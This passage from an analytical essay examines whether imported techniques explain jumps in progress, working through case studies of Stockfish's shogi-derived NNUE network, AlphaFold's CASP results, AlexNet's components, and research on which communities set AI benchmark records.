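| Superconductor of 1987 | 2 | less | No |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 1.5 | less | No |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 1 | less | Unclear |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1 | more | Yes, from land |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 1 | more | No |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 1 | less | No |

Four of the ten events used an imported technique, or three if we leave out the second telegraph cable because the first had already crossed the same ocean. Ten cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. If they were a random sample, four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%.

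We can't use AI Impacts' novelty scores to count imported methods, because a new approach to a problem may be either an import or an invention. The scores often don't match whether a method was imported. Nuclear weapons get the highest score, but nobody had used a nuclear explosive for anything else first. The second telegraph cable gets only 1, although it relied on a method already proven on land.

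Missiles, like aeroplanes, improved elsewhere until they had enough range to cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to get across. Before that, the fastest way to carry a military payload across was an aircraft that averaged 288 knots. The record was therefore certain to jump as soon as a missile had enough range.

Novelty seems to accompany large, robust jumps. Only six of the 63 events in the catalog scored 4 or 5 for novelty, and four of those six are in the table. If novelty were unrelated to large, robust jumps, that much overlap would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the same group judged both novelty and robustness, and a huge jump can make its cause look newer in hindsight.

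The new approach can also come before the biggest jump. The first of the ceramic superconductors, found in 1986, scored 3.5 for novelty and was 26 years ahead of the trend. A related compound found the following year scored only 2 but was 140 years ahead. Someone who looked for a cause only at the date of the larger jump could give the second compound credit that belongs partly to the first.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI that lists the jumps and gives a cause for each. The best we can do is apply the tests to individual cases, preferably in fields with long records.

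### A neural network from computer shogi

Chess has one of the longest records in AI. Until August 2020, its leading program, Stockfish, judged positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned over many years. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the small neural network that replaced this formula, which programmers had first used in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors.

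Stockfish's developers compared the network with the old formula in two long matches. In the first, each side had one processor thread and ten seconds, plus a tenth of a second per move. The network won 24,193 of the 60,000 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of 93 Elo points, give or take two. In the second match, each side had eight threads and twice as much time, or about sixteen times as much compute, and the lead barely changed, at 89 points.

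These matches pass the equal-compute test for play. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched at half the speed of the old one, so it won while examining fewer positions. This comparison excludes the compute used to train the network on earlier searches of millions of positions.

To convert the gain into years, we need an earlier rate of progress. Stockfish's developers announced in 2021 that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top program of 2016, or about 80 points a year. That figure includes the network's own 93 points, so the second row below subtracts them. The third row uses the Swedish rating list from 2001 to 2007, when the hardware stayed the same. We don't need to subtract any elapsed time, because the developers compared two versions from the same date.

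| Earlier rate | Elo points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2016–2021 | 80 | 1.2 years |
| Stockfish, without the first 93 points | 61 | 1.5 years |
| Swedish list, 2001–2007 | 38 | 2.5 years |

Even the largest estimate is smaller than the raw jump of about four years that Rybka made in 2008. The last row probably overstates the jump, because matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The second row probably understates it a little, because the rate still includes later improvements to the network. The jump would reach ten years only if chess programs had been improving by less than 9.3 points a year.

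Running the removal test later gives a larger figure. According to the Stockfish wiki, the handwritten formula was about 250 points weaker than the network when the developers deleted it in August 2023. Most of the network's measured advantage thus appeared after the jump, at an average of about 52 points a year. But the developers had little reason to keep improving a formula they rarely used, and they had adjusted the rest of the program to suit the network. They credited the strength of version 12, the first release with the network, partly to such tuning. The 2020 matches are therefore a fairer measure of what the network contributed when it was added.

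*Evolution of a Chess Fish* lists Dragon, Scorpio and RubiChess among the rival programs that also use the method, but doesn't report how much each one gained. The fourth test is therefore only partly complete.

How much of the idea came from shogi is also uncertain. Chess programs such as Leela Chess Zero already judged positions with neural networks and ran best on graphics chips. Shogi programmers contributed a network that worked well with the fast search of a traditional program on an ordinary processor. The technique therefore counts as an import from shogi only if it is defined as this particular kind of network, rather than as any use of a neural network to judge positions. Under that narrower definition, the 2020 matches are unusually good evidence of its effect.

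### AlphaFold's two jumps

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and its function depends heavily on the shape it folds into. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting these shapes in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes scientists have recently measured but not yet published. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable relative of known shape to copy from.

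The main score is the GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Each *P* is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within that many ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position. If 40% of these atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 70.

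Google DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, with a program called AlphaFold. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that the advance at that contest was about 1.8 times the recent average. Since the contests are two years apart, that equals 3.6 years of progress in two, a jump of 1.6 years. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) gives the scores as 40 before the contest and about 58 after it. If that 18-point gain was 1.8 times the average, the average advance was about 10 points per contest, or 5 points a year.

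At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's redesigned program, AlphaFold2, did so well that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. A later biochemistry paper, *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*, puts the best scores at about 35 in 2006 and 90 in 2020. We can combine these figures into a rough record and measure both jumps against a short trend and a long one:

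| Earlier trend | CASP13, from 40 to 58 | CASP14, from 58 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Since CASP10 in 2012 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Since 2006 | 34 years | 15 years |

On the long trend, AlphaFold and AlphaFold2 are both moderate discontinuities. AlphaFold's is larger, even though AlphaFold2 gained almost twice as many points, because scores had risen by only half a point a year between 2006 and 2016. AlQuraishi describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation, followed by substantial advances at CASP11 and CASP12. AI Impacts normally starts a new trend after two unusually fast results in a row, so under its rule the short trend is the better choice, and on that trend neither jump reaches ten years of progress.

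The long-trend figure for CASP13 also depends heavily on the 2006 score. If that score had been 30 instead of 35, the jump would shrink from 34 years to 16. The two trends don't fit together well either, because two advances of 10 points between 2012 and 2016 would put the 2012 score at only 20, well below the 2006 score. The organisers use new proteins for each contest, and some sets are harder than others, so we shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points.

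The short trend has the opposite weakness. It makes a ten-year jump at CASP14 impossible, because even a perfect score of 100 would have been only 4.6 years ahead of the trend. The practical limit is below 100, since scientists can't measure the true shapes exactly. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* found a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024, as we would expect if AlphaFold2 had already come close to that limit.

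We can avoid choosing a trend by comparing each program with its rivals on the same proteins. CASP ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which measure how far a group's predictions are above the average. AlphaFold's total in free modelling was 52.8, about 1.4 times the next group's 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. AlphaFold2's total was two to three times that of the next group. Z-scores can favour an unusual method, because groups with similar methods cluster near the average, but the difference between the two contests is large. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi similarly describes the first result as fast but within the usual expectations of academic progress, and the second as something very different.

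### Dividing the credit for AlphaFold

At CASP13, the second-placed team advanced by about the average amount. If DeepMind, a new entrant, had stayed away, the record would have risen by about 10 points instead of 18, and there would have been no jump. In that sense, DeepMind accounts for all 1.6 years. But this doesn't show what produced its extra 8 points, which could have come from its network, its engineering, its compute or the number of people it assigned to the problem.

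The other 10 points also depended on new methods. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so researchers can infer which residues are in contact by finding pairs that have changed together in related proteins. Biologists had been using this idea for years, but they became better at extracting the information. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues report in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* that the precision of the best contact predictions rose from 47% at CASP12 to over 70% at CASP13, after four years of significant improvements. If precision was 21% at CASP10, as the biochemistry paper reports, this gain put it about a year and a half ahead of its own trend, and AlphaFold's score was ahead of its trend by a similar amount.

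Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, attribute the progress at CASP13 to deep learning that predicts the distances between residues. AlphaFold's version used a network with 220 residual blocks, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. Residual blocks contain shortcuts that make very deep networks easier to train. Researchers had developed them to recognise images, and they transfer to proteins because a table of distances between every pair of residues resembles an image. This part of AlphaFold clearly passes the first test for an import.

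It is less clear how much the methods borrowed from image recognition contributed. AlphaFold's developers credited the depth of the network, the large sections of protein it could examine at once, about 29,000 training proteins, modern training techniques and detailed predictions of distance. Only some of these came from image recognition. DeepMind's *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* also describes three ways of turning the predicted distances into a shape. One used simple gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusted the shape to fit the predictions better. Rivals could use the same public protein structures, so data probably explains little of DeepMind's lead.

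A new entrant is a poor explanation for the second jump, since DeepMind had already taken part two years earlier. The main visible change was the design. AlphaFold2 relied heavily on attention, the operation a transformer uses to compare different parts of its input. Attention had already succeeded in language processing, and DeepMind combined it with new components for handling three-dimensional geometry. It's impossible to tell from the contest scores how much attention and the new components each contributed. DeepMind may also have spent more on compute and staff.

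AlphaFold2 does well on the fourth test. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reported that the most successful approaches at CASP15 in 2022 incorporated AlphaFold, so success no longer depended on having DeepMind's team. But groups that use DeepMind's trained network also benefit from the compute DeepMind used to train it, so their success doesn't separate the method from the hardware. CASP has no division in which everyone trains with the same compute, so any percentage of the jump credited to AlphaFold's hardware would be a guess.

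The evidence suggests that roughly 10 of the 18 points at CASP13 matched what the rest of the field was achieving with similar ideas, and the other 8 were specific to DeepMind. I would credit most of the CASP14 jump to the new design, because the same team had made a much smaller advance with the old one. I am much less confident about how to split that credit between attention and the parts DeepMind invented.

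### Where AlexNet's parts came from

AlexNet, which was three to six years early, consisted mostly of existing parts. Researchers had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since around 1990, and a Swiss team had trained them on GPUs and won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. The rectified linear unit, a simple function that helped AlexNet learn quickly, had already worked in other neural networks. The newest major part was dropout, which came from the Toronto group that built AlexNet. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on memorised details.

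AlexNet therefore passes the first test, and also the fourth, because most ImageNet entrants used similar networks the next year. The evidence on compute is weaker. AlexNet's developers trained a version on one GPU instead of two, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. Its error rate was 1.2 points higher, a small part of the 9.4 points by which AlexNet beat the previous year's winner. Halving the hardware would not have removed the jump, but the comparison doesn't show whether using hardware ten or a hundred times slower would have. ImageNet's large collection of labelled pictures probably affected the timing too. It can't explain why AlexNet beat rivals who had the same pictures, but it may explain why such networks had not won earlier contests that had far fewer pictures.

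### Who sets the records

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied the people behind records instead of the methods. The study linked 1,943 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code to their research papers, then grouped researchers and institutions into communities using connections beyond co-authorship. Communities that included several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the record.

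*AI research* (2021), the European Commission's summary of the study, adds that a community was more likely to beat the record if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. AlphaFold fits this only partly, because DeepMind belonged to a giant but was new to the contest when it first won. Stockfish fits even less well, because volunteers from several programming communities brought the network over from shogi.

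Mixed communities may set more records because they have more compute, so membership of one should not be treated as the cause of a jump. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Suppose that half of all entries that use a lot of compute set a record, compared with a tenth of the others, whoever submits them. If 60% of entries from mixed communities and 20% of entries from universities use a lot of compute, the mixed communities will set a record with 34% of their entries and the universities with 18%, even though collaboration made no difference.

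Persistence is just as hard to interpret. A group may set a record because it has worked on a benchmark for years, or it may keep working on the benchmark because its early results were good. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that their results don't extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. Tracing their findings to causes would require adding the method, compute and training data for each of the 1,943 results, then checking whether the record-setting methods had already worked elsewhere.
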